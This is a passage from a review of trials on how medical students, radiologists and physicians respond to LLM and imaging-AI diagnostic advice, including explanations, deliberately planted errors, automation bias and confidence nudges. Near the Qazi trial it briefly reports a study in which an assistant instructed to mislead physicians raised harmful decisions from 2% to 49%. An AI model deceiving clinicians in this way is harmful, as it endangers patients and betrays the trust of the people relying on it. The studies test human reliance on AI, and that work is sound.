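Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a much less favourable result in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They randomly divided 111 medical students, who had finished their foundational courses but not begun their main clinical rotations, into three groups of 37. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw only correct AI-generated explanations, and one saw only misleading ones. Solan's *Study* (2026), a trade-press report on the trial, gives the main figures.

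| | No explanation | Correct | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Errors that matched the option promoted by the misleading text | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (scale of 1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Misleading explanations cut the odds of a right answer to about 0.36 times those of the control group, while correct explanations made no significant difference. Both kinds raised confidence by about the same amount, even on questions that students got wrong. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who saw misleading explanations were similarly confident in both cases.

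The control group's results look like guesswork. On questions with five options, guessing would get 20% of the answers right, and each wrong option would account for a quarter of the errors. These students had little knowledge to help them resist a misleading argument.

Students should also have had a lot to gain from a correct explanation. Those in the misleading group chose the promoted option about 64% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group (the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that matched that option). If correct explanations had been equally persuasive, accuracy in the group that received them should have been near 64%, not 23%. The students' choices therefore contradict the idea that right and wrong explanations persuade equally, even though both raised confidence by the same amount. One possible reason is that the misleading texts promoted a specific option,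 while the correct ones discussed the medicine without pointing so clearly to an answer.

The persuasiveness of the explanations also varied by question. On questions where they were most persuasive, 82% of students who saw misleading explanations chose the wrong answer those explanations promoted, compared with 18% of the control group. On questions where they were less persuasive, the figures were 42% and 23%.

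### Why one study found a net benefit

The results differ partly because the share of wrong advice differed. Khanna's students met about four wrong recommendations in 15 cases, so the net effect weights the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice by how often each occurred. In Teng's trial, one group saw only misleading explanations, so comparing the groups gives harm and benefit equal weight. Even after reweighting, with a gain of 2 points and a loss of 12, an AI that was right 73% of the time, as in Khanna's study, would still produce a net loss of 1.8 points. It would have to be right about 86% of the time to break even.

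The two studies also used different comparison conditions. Khanna and colleagues compared explained advice with the same advice unexplained. Teng's control group saw no explanation and, judging by its scores, no AI answer either. It would be fairer to compare Khanna's explained advice with the students' unaided first answers. The subgroup figures imply that explained advice raised accuracy from roughly 55% to 94% when the AI was right, and lowered it from roughly 30% to 9% when it was wrong. By this measure, wrong advice lowered accuracy at least as much in Khanna's study as in Teng's. The studies differ mainly in how much correct explanations helped, which was nearly 40 points in Khanna's and 2 in Teng's.

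How the errors arose also matters. Khanna's wrong explanations accompanied real GPT-4o mistakes, which tended to be on questions that students also found hard. Teng and colleagues wrote their wrong explanations to mislead, often using accurate premises to support a false conclusion. They acknowledge that comparing entirely correct with entirely incorrect explanations may overstate the effect of real AI errors, which are often less clear-cut.

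Khanna's students had completed core clinical rotations, so they were better placed to recognise a sound argument. Sample size may also matter, because Teng's trial had only 37 students in each group and could have missed a modest benefit, though it is unlikely to have missed one of 40 points. Medical students can benefit from LLMs. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with LLM support diagnosed more accurately than both unaided students and the LLM alone, but the trial did not test the effect of the explanations separately.

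### From students to practising physicians

These experiments show that people with some medical training can abandon a right answer when an AI argues for a wrong one. They are a poor guide to how often experienced doctors would do this. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts and has one right answer, whereas a doctor can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague.

Khanna and colleagues call their students physicians and argue that real physicians, working under time pressure, would probably be more susceptible. They did not test this, and in the dermatology study students relied on the AI more than physicians did. But NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which errors planted in ChatGPT's advice misled even practising physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training.

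## Radiologists given three formats of explanation

The best evidence that explanations improve medical decisions comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 101 practising American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients each. The trial compared three ways of presenting an LLM's advice. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning made more correct diagnoses than those who saw a plain diagnosis, a ranked list or no AI advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice the AI's mistakes, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

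### Cases and formats

The radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The original quiz is multiple-choice, but here the radiologists typed their own diagnoses, and the researchers counted partly correct answers as wrong. They randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups:

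- No AI: the case alone.
- Plain diagnosis: one diagnosis, with no reasons or a brief rationale that mostly restated the case.
- Ranked list: five possible diagnoses, the likeliest first, each with a short justification. Doctors call this a differential diagnosis.
- Chain-of-thought: one diagnosis, with the reasoning steps behind it.

An early 2024 version of GPT-4 wrote the advice, and the researchers left its errors in. The lists and chains-of-thought were about 200 words long, and the plain diagnoses about 60. Each format needed its own prompt, so GPT-4 sometimes reached different diagnoses for the same patient. The formats therefore differed in how often the advice was right as well as in how it was explained.

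The journal article dates the experiment to late 2025. That is probably a mistake, because Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) released a preprint with the same results in March of that year.

### Accuracy

The table shows the results for each format. An answer counts as following the AI if it matches the AI's diagnosis or, in the ranked-list format, the first diagnosis listed.

| | Plain diagnosis | Ranked list | Chain-of-thought |
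|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis), 80% (any of five) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a right diagnosis, explanation correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis, explanation incorrect | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
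| Followed a wrong diagnosis, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, explanation incorrect | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Chain-of-thought explanations beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the difference.

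Specialists benefited too. On cases within their own subspecialty, such as brain imaging for neuroradiologists, chain-of-thought raised accuracy by 13.0 points over no AI.

Each radiologist saw only one format, so the chain-of-thought group may have contained better diagnosticians, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge. When they adjusted for experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the group's advantage over no AI grew to 15.1 points (7.0 to 23.2). The article also reports adjusted advantages of 7.0 points over the plain diagnosis and 3.9 over the ranked list, neither significant. These two figures look mislabelled, because they are close to the other formats' own gains over no AI (5.0 and 2.5 points before adjustment), and the article also gives the 7.0 figure as a comparison with the no-AI group. If they are mislabelled, chain-of-thought kept a lead of about 8 points over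 the plain diagnosis and 11 over the list.

### Whether the reasoning exposed errors

When the chain-of-thought was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. When a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation was wrong, they did so 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning made them no better at rejecting errors. It seems protective only when compared with the ranked list, where they followed a wrong first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, nevertheless warns that short answers, as well as lists, can lead to misplaced confidence.

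The results for chain-of-thought explanations give no evidence that radiologists used the reasoning to screen the advice. If they had been checking it, mistakes should have made them hesitate, but when the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 94.0% of the time with an incorrect explanation and 90.8% with a correct one. Acceptance of the other two formats was 9 to 13 points lower when the explanation was incorrect. The researchers did not assign correct and incorrect explanations at random, so the flawed chains-of-thought may have accompanied cases that radiologists could easily solve alone.

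Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis from the AI also often failed to find the right one. In 100 cases like these, the chain-of-thought AI would be right on 80, and the radiologists would follow it on at least 73 of those. Spitzer and colleagues report that the LLM alone outscored every group, so the radiologists must have scored below 80. They would therefore be right on at most about 7 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, although they would reject its diagnosis on about 14. In at least about half of those rejections, they would choose another wrong diagnosis.

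These rates all come from very few texts, so one unusually convincing or unconvincing text could shift them noticeably. Of the 20 cases, four had wrong chains-of-thought (80% accuracy), five had wrong plain diagnoses, and seven had lists with a wrong first entry. The rates also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

None of the four wrong chains of thought contained a correct explanation, so the trial could not test how radiologists respond to accurate observations that lead to a false conclusion. *Fool Me Once* (2024) suggests that this combination is dangerous. It compared written explanations, heat maps and both together in medical imaging, and found that correct explanations of wrong AI answers misled people into agreeing with the AI.

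### Why a list of alternatives may increase fixation

In this trial, radiologists followed wrong advice most often when the AI gave them a list of possible diagnoses. This was unexpected, because doctors learn to write out such lists so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop considering other options because a list of five looks complete. They cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's research on fault trees, branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. People shown such a diagram tend to overlook possibilities missing from it, and Spitzer and colleagues argue that longer lists strengthen this illusion of completeness. When a doctor writes the list, the effort of thinking up alternatives may prevent fixation, and an AI's list removes that effort.

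An illusion of completeness can explain why radiologists didn't look beyond the list, but not why they chose its first entry. GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 13 of the 20 cases and second in three of the other seven. The lists contained the right diagnosis as often as the chains-of-thought did. Radiologists often passed over the right diagnosis when it was on the list, probably because they took the order as a sign of how likely each diagnosis was, although GPT-4 had not calculated any probabilities to produce that order.

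The cases may also have contributed. The first diagnosis listed was wrong in more cases than the diagnoses in the other formats, and some of these wrong diagnoses may have been tempting because they were close to the truth. Researchers would need to present the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the mistake.

### How much of the advantage came from a more accurate AI

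GPT-4 was right five percentage points more often with chain-of-thought than with the plain diagnosis. Radiologists followed right advice about 90% of the time, so this difference would add at most about 4.5 points to their score. That leaves at least about 2.7 points of chain-of-thought's 7.2-point advantage over the plain diagnosis for the reasoning itself. The chain-of-thought diagnosis was right 15 points more often than the list's first entry. If radiologists paid attention only to that entry, this difference could account for chain-of-thought's whole 9.7-point advantage over the list.

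Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were both correct in all three formats or both wrong in all three. On these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with chain-of-thought, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. The advantage of chain-of-thought was no longer significant.

The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and scores this high imply that the AI was right on nearly all of them. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about whether reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. All three groups also scored close to perfect, which left little room for one format to beat another.

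The researchers also ran a regression on all the cases, controlling for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. With chain-of-thought, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times those with the plain diagnosis (95% interval 1.1 to 2.5) and 2.8 times those with the ranked list (1.9 to 4.0). This is the best evidence that the format itself mattered. But the cases aren't fully comparable even with these controls, because the AI's errors fell on partly different patients in each format, and the analysis depends on one text per patient in each format.

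A separate adjustment for decision time, the length of the AI's text and the length of the radiologist's answer reduced the lead over no AI to 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1) and the lead over the plain diagnosis to about 2.5 points. This adjustment probably corrects for too much, because longer text is part of what distinguishes a chain-of-thought from a plain diagnosis.

The benefit of chain-of-thought advice over no advice holds under every adjustment except the eight-case check, which was too small to test it well. There is moderate evidence that chain-of-thought advice also beats a plain diagnosis from an equally accurate AI. If that advantage is real, the chain-of-thought format may have led radiologists to accept right diagnoses more readily, or to find the right answer more often after rejecting a wrong one. It probably did not help them resist wrong advice, because they followed wrong diagnoses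 about equally often in both formats. Researchers have also tested reasoning formats on non-clinicians, who have far less knowledge to check the reasoning against.

### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring right advice

Helping clinicians accept correct advice can be more valuable than it sounds. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 people from ten countries look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Because the same people read the scans in all three conditions, differences in skill between groups could not distort the results as they might have in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues.

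*The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, a summary by the physician Yesil (2026), reports that 50 of the readers were radiologists and 75 were trainees or doctors from other fields, and that the AI was right on 80% of scans.

Gaube and colleagues found that ignoring right advice lowered accuracy more than following wrong advice did. But the AI was right 80% of the time, so readers had four times as many chances to ignore right advice as to follow wrong advice. Suppose readers reject 10% of right predictions and accept 35% of wrong ones. In 100 scans, they make 8 errors by ignoring the AI and 7 by following it, even though they are much worse at handling wrong advice. The finding therefore applies to this AI and doesn't show that clinicians are generally too sceptical.

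Readers tended to ignore correct advice when they were very uncertain. Annotated predictions reduced this under-reliance and improved accuracy and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability, because a reader can check a spot that the AI marks as blood, whereas a scan without bleeding has no single place to check.

The size of the benefit from annotations is less clear. Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct reading by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28), which would raise a reader's accuracy from 70% to about 81%. But that figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. It also leaves out the scans the AI got wrong, where a convincing annotation could do harm. Annotated advice did not make readers significantly faster even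 when it was correct, perhaps because they spent time checking the marks.

### Under-reliance in other specialties

Several studies found that other clinicians also often disregard good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases (487 of 569). In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, people judging hotel reviews switched to correct advice about three to four times as often as the dermatologists did.

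*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar pattern among doctors examining the oesophagus for early signs of cancer. They disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. They used a correct suggestion to fix an initial mistake in only 8% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was correct.

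*Calibrating Reliance* tested more than 300 medical professionals on six kinds of task, including knee scans and heart tracings. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two points, and ignoring the AI was more common and did more harm than trusting it too much. Participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, as did the dermatologists and endoscopists in the other two studies, so some of the under-reliance in all three may come from people sticking to their first answer.

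Radiologists can also misjudge how much the AI's opinion adds to their own. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper in which the economist Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. A radiologist and an AI reading the same scan can be misled by the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

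## Physicians given AI advice with planted errors

Spitzer and colleagues had few errors to study because they used only the mistakes GPT-4 happened to make. Researchers who plant errors can choose how many to include, and can compare physicians who see wrong advice with physicians who see correct advice about the same patients. But a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one the AI would have made by itself.

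### A deliberately biased model

Before LLMs, explanations in medical imaging were mostly heat maps. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to let clinicians review the reasoning behind a medical AI's predictions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a review would help clinicians notice that a model was systematically flawed.

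Researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Each clinician also judged three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction.

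The table shows the clinicians' accuracy, with the change from the baseline in brackets.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

According to The Hospitalist, accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, and each patient required three assessments. If each assessment was a yes-or-no judgment, guessing would score 50%, so the biased model eliminated about half of the clinicians' advantage over guessing.

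The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval rules out a full recovery, but the heat maps could have undone more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

Some of the heat maps showed the model's flaw. For patients over 80, they could highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia. But a clinician who sees a coloured patch over a bone still has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Even a clinician who realised what the model was doing would not know whether this patient had pneumonia, since plenty of 80-year-olds do. The explanation was fairly faithful to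 the model, but it did little to help clinicians check its answer.

Accuracy was slightly higher with the heat maps under both models, so they do not seem to have persuaded anyone of wrong answers either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes the accompanying *JAMA* editorial, which warned that time pressure would probably compound such errors in practice.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

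Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested written advice from an LLM on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026, and its main figures are also in the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could use their normal reference sources and could also choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*,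 describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

One case described a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, notes that the advice supported this diagnosis with results from an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, although the information the physicians had did not mention one. A reader could have caught this error by looking for the test in the case description.

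Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. They judged whether the list of possible diagnoses was accurate, whether the evidence cited for and against them was appropriate, and whether the proposed next steps were good. The main outcome combines these grades into a percentage. A secondary outcome measures only whether the participating physician's first-choice diagnosis was right.

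| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The raw differences are a little smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, versus 19.7 in the other group), as we would expect if the errors ruined some answers and didn't affect others.

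NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The 14-point fall therefore probably understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. If the score averages all six cases and the errors hurt only the three that contained them, the fall on those three was about 28 points. If physicians who never opened the advice lost nothing, the fall among those who did was about 40 points (28 / 0.7). The 40-point figure is rough because a physician may have consulted ChatGPT on some cases and not others.

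Those 28 or 40 points don't measure how much worse ChatGPT made physicians, because no group in the trial worked without AI. On the three altered cases, the comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its score above what physicians would have scored alone. If physicians would have scored 75% alone, 85% with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice, for example, then 10 of the 28 points would be help that the group with wrong advice didn't get, and only 18 would be harm. Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy, so their 11.3 points are a loss compared with having no AI.

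The trial also cannot show whether the training was useful because, as Bihorac points out, everyone took the course, leaving no untrained group for comparison. The result does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to make physicians reliably reject errors that their medical education should have enabled them to recognize. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard on 72 physicians with AI training.

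We also don't know how the explanations affected the physicians, because Qazi and colleagues did not show anyone the same wrong diagnoses without explanations. The invented electromyogram may have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing, or it may have helped some physicians notice an error they would otherwise have accepted.

These errors were set in advance, and an assistant instructed to mislead physicians may do more damage. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) report that such an assistant raised the rate of harmful decisions among 225 physicians from 2% to 49%.

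### Whether the source of the error matters

Qazi and colleagues call their result automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that it is the ordinary effect of wrong information on reasoning, whatever the source, rather than a bias towards machines. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter could mislead a doctor in the same way.

The design of the trial leaves it open to this objection. All the advice came from ChatGPT, and the groups differed only in whether some of it was wrong. To separate the two interpretations, researchers would have to give other physicians the same errors and attribute them to a colleague or a textbook. The quantity of interest would then be:

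extra effect of the AI source = (score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right human advice − score with wrong human advice)

A clearly positive result means that physicians are more vulnerable to bad advice when it comes from a machine, while a result close to zero means that they are about equally vulnerable whatever the source.

Several years before the trial in Pakistan, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues ran a similar comparison with X-rays. In *Do as AI say* (2021), they gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the label attributed it to an AI for a randomly chosen half of the physicians and to an experienced radiologist for the rest. Everyone received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two.

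Inaccurate advice did a lot of harm under either label. The 138 radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine did about 38% better. The label had no significant effect on either group's accuracy or on how much wrong advice reduced it. This favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but the estimates are imprecise. The margins of error, calculated from the published standard errors, are wide enough that the label could have changed the effect of wrong advice, measured in odds, by a factor of more than two.

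Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but their diagnoses were no more or less accurate. This suggests that they followed the advice anyway, even though a survey would have recorded them as sceptical of AI.

About 42% of the internal and emergency physicians and about 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice. Gaube and colleagues call these physicians "susceptible", but some of them would have misread the X-rays without any advice. It is unknown how many, because the study had no condition without advice.

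The X-ray result may not hold for LLMs. The physicians in that 2021 study read brief advice written by people, whereas GPT-4o can generate arguments for its diagnosis at whatever length the user likes. The physicians in Pakistan also chose to consult GPT-4o, and someone who decides to ask ChatGPT may give its answer more weight than someone who is simply shown an AI's advice. A direct test would present the same planted errors in the same fluent prose, labelled in some cases as an AI's advice and in others as a person's.

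Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "automation bias". The term refers to a failure to check a machine's output, and physicians can show it even if they would be just as careless with a colleague's opinion. But Qazi and colleagues measured physicians' diagnoses, not how carefully they checked the AI's advice. A physician could check a wrong recommendation carefully and still find it convincing.

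The remedy may depend on which interpretation is right. Teaching physicians about the weaknesses of LLMs makes most sense if they trust machines in particular too much. If they are bad at resisting wrong suggestions from any source, the timing of the advice may matter more. Gaube and colleagues observe that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and can then argue about the answer, while an automated system may present its suggestion before they have formed a view.

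### Keeping to a label that the evidence contradicts

Physicians working on written cases never learn whether the advice was right. In ordinary practice they see whether patients get better, which might expose a faulty system over time. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this possibility in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians, who had on average more than ten years of experience.

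The physicians saw 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, and could give them an invented drug whose effectiveness was unproven. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician read this label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it.

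The AI gave no reasons for its classifications, so the experiments measure deference to a label alone and do not show what an explanation would have added.

At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

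| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The shares treated are averages over all 60 patients, so they include early decisions, when physicians had only the label to go on and following it was reasonable. The final ratings are better evidence of a failure to learn, because the physicians had seen every outcome by then and still rated the drug about 20 points more effective for patients with the favourable label.

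Chance differences in patients' outcomes cannot explain this, because they would favour the low-sensitivity patients as often as the others and would mostly cancel out across the 105 physicians in the first experiment. For an individual physician, the two recovery rates could easily differ by 14 points by chance, since the average physician treated only about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other.

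A better explanation for the first experiment is that the physicians' own decisions made the label look right. They gave the drug to fewer of the patients labelled as having low sensitivity, so fewer of those patients recovered. Combining the treatment shares with the recovery rates gives an overall recovery rate of about 65% under the favourable label and 48% under the other. A physician who noticed only who got better would conclude that the label was right. To see the mistake, physicians had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. About five more of the 30 patients in the low-sensitivity group would have recovered if the physicians had treated them as often as the rest.

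In the second experiment this could not happen, since 70% of patients recovered regardless of treatment, yet the gap in the ratings was just as wide. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people see a cause wherever treatment and recovery often occur together, and physicians who treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients saw more of them take the drug and recover. Physicians who gave more doses to a group did tend to rate the drug as more effective for that group, with a correlation of 0.57 for patients labelled as having low sensitivity and 0.23 for the others. But believing the drug worked could also have led physicians to prescribe it more.

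Physicians gave nearly the same ratings to a drug that worked and one that did nothing. Part of the reason may be how they understood the question. A physician who took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recover would answer 70 in both experiments, which is close to the ratings for patients with the favourable label. That reading would explain why physicians overrated the useless drug, but not why they rated it differently for the two groups of patients.

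Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here too, because nobody saw the same labels attributed to a human specialist. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run similar experiments with members of the public, without saying that the classification came from an AI, and found the same pattern. This isn't a clean test, because the participants and the description both differed, but it suggests that the label did not have to be attributed to an AI to be effective. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict how often they gave the drug.

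Vinas and colleagues accept that some of the deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and could not examine the patients or read their histories. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The instructions did not mention whether this one had been validated, and the physicians may well have assumed it had. That could justify treating by the label at first, and perhaps even distrusting a short run of surprising outcomes, but it is harder to defend rating a useless drug at 67.6 after 60 patients. When asked afterwards how reliable the AI's classification had been, physicians in the first experiment rated it 3.65 out of 5 on average.

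## Measures to make physicians check AI advice

In the trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of AI training did not stop physicians from accepting planted errors. Researchers have therefore tried changing what people see while making a decision, and when they see it. Such a measure helps only if it makes people reject more wrong advice without rejecting too much correct advice.

### A traffic light beside the advice

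The same group tested one measure in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, released in June 2026. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that the physicians could choose to consult. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw a behavioural nudge, a change to the display that steers people's attention but leaves them free to choose.

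The nudge had two parts, which appeared when a physician opened a recommendation. At the top was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, a number and a coloured light rated the recommendation for the case at hand. The trial's registration explains that three LLMs (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

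- Red: average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange: it was above ChatGPT's usual accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: it was 100%.

Reviewers graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning much as in the group's earlier trial, without knowing who had seen the nudge. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That figure combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether physicians became less willing to accept right advice. If the nudge did not change scores when the advice was right, it must have raised them by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it lowered scores by 4 points on right advice, it must have raised them by about 19 on wrong advice. The distinction matters because AI advice in ordinary use is usually wrong much less than half the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the first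 pair of effects would raise overall scores by about 1.5 points, and the second would lower them by about 1.7.

Some loss is plausible because of how the colours were assigned. A recommendation got a green light only if all three models rated it with complete confidence, so many correct recommendations would probably get an orange light, and some a red one. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 90%, a correct recommendation that the models rated at 85% would get a red light.

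The higher score also doesn't prove that physicians checked the advice more carefully. The traffic light is AI advice too, and a physician could do better simply by distrusting every recommendation marked red. That works only as long as the light is reliable, and it may have been unusually reliable here, because an LLM can probably spot an error that a researcher planted more easily than one it would make itself. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, one of the three ratings comes from the same model, and the other two models may share the mistake.

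### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Everyone in the nudge group saw both parts, so the trial cannot separate their effects. An experiment with lay people suggests that the rating for the individual case was the more useful part. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, recruited 272 American adults online and asked each to judge which of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as their age, education and working hours. Four of the five groups had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

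| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The researchers calculated accuracy on similar people by training a second model to sort cases into groups where the AI tended to be right or wrong. Only participants who saw this figure or a confidence score did significantly better than those without AI, and they also outscored the AI itself. Overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it does not help readers decide which predictions to doubt. However, participants shown accuracy on similar people scored only 1.9 points higher than those shown overall accuracy. That difference is about one standard error, so the experiment does not establish that showing accuracy on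 similar people works better.

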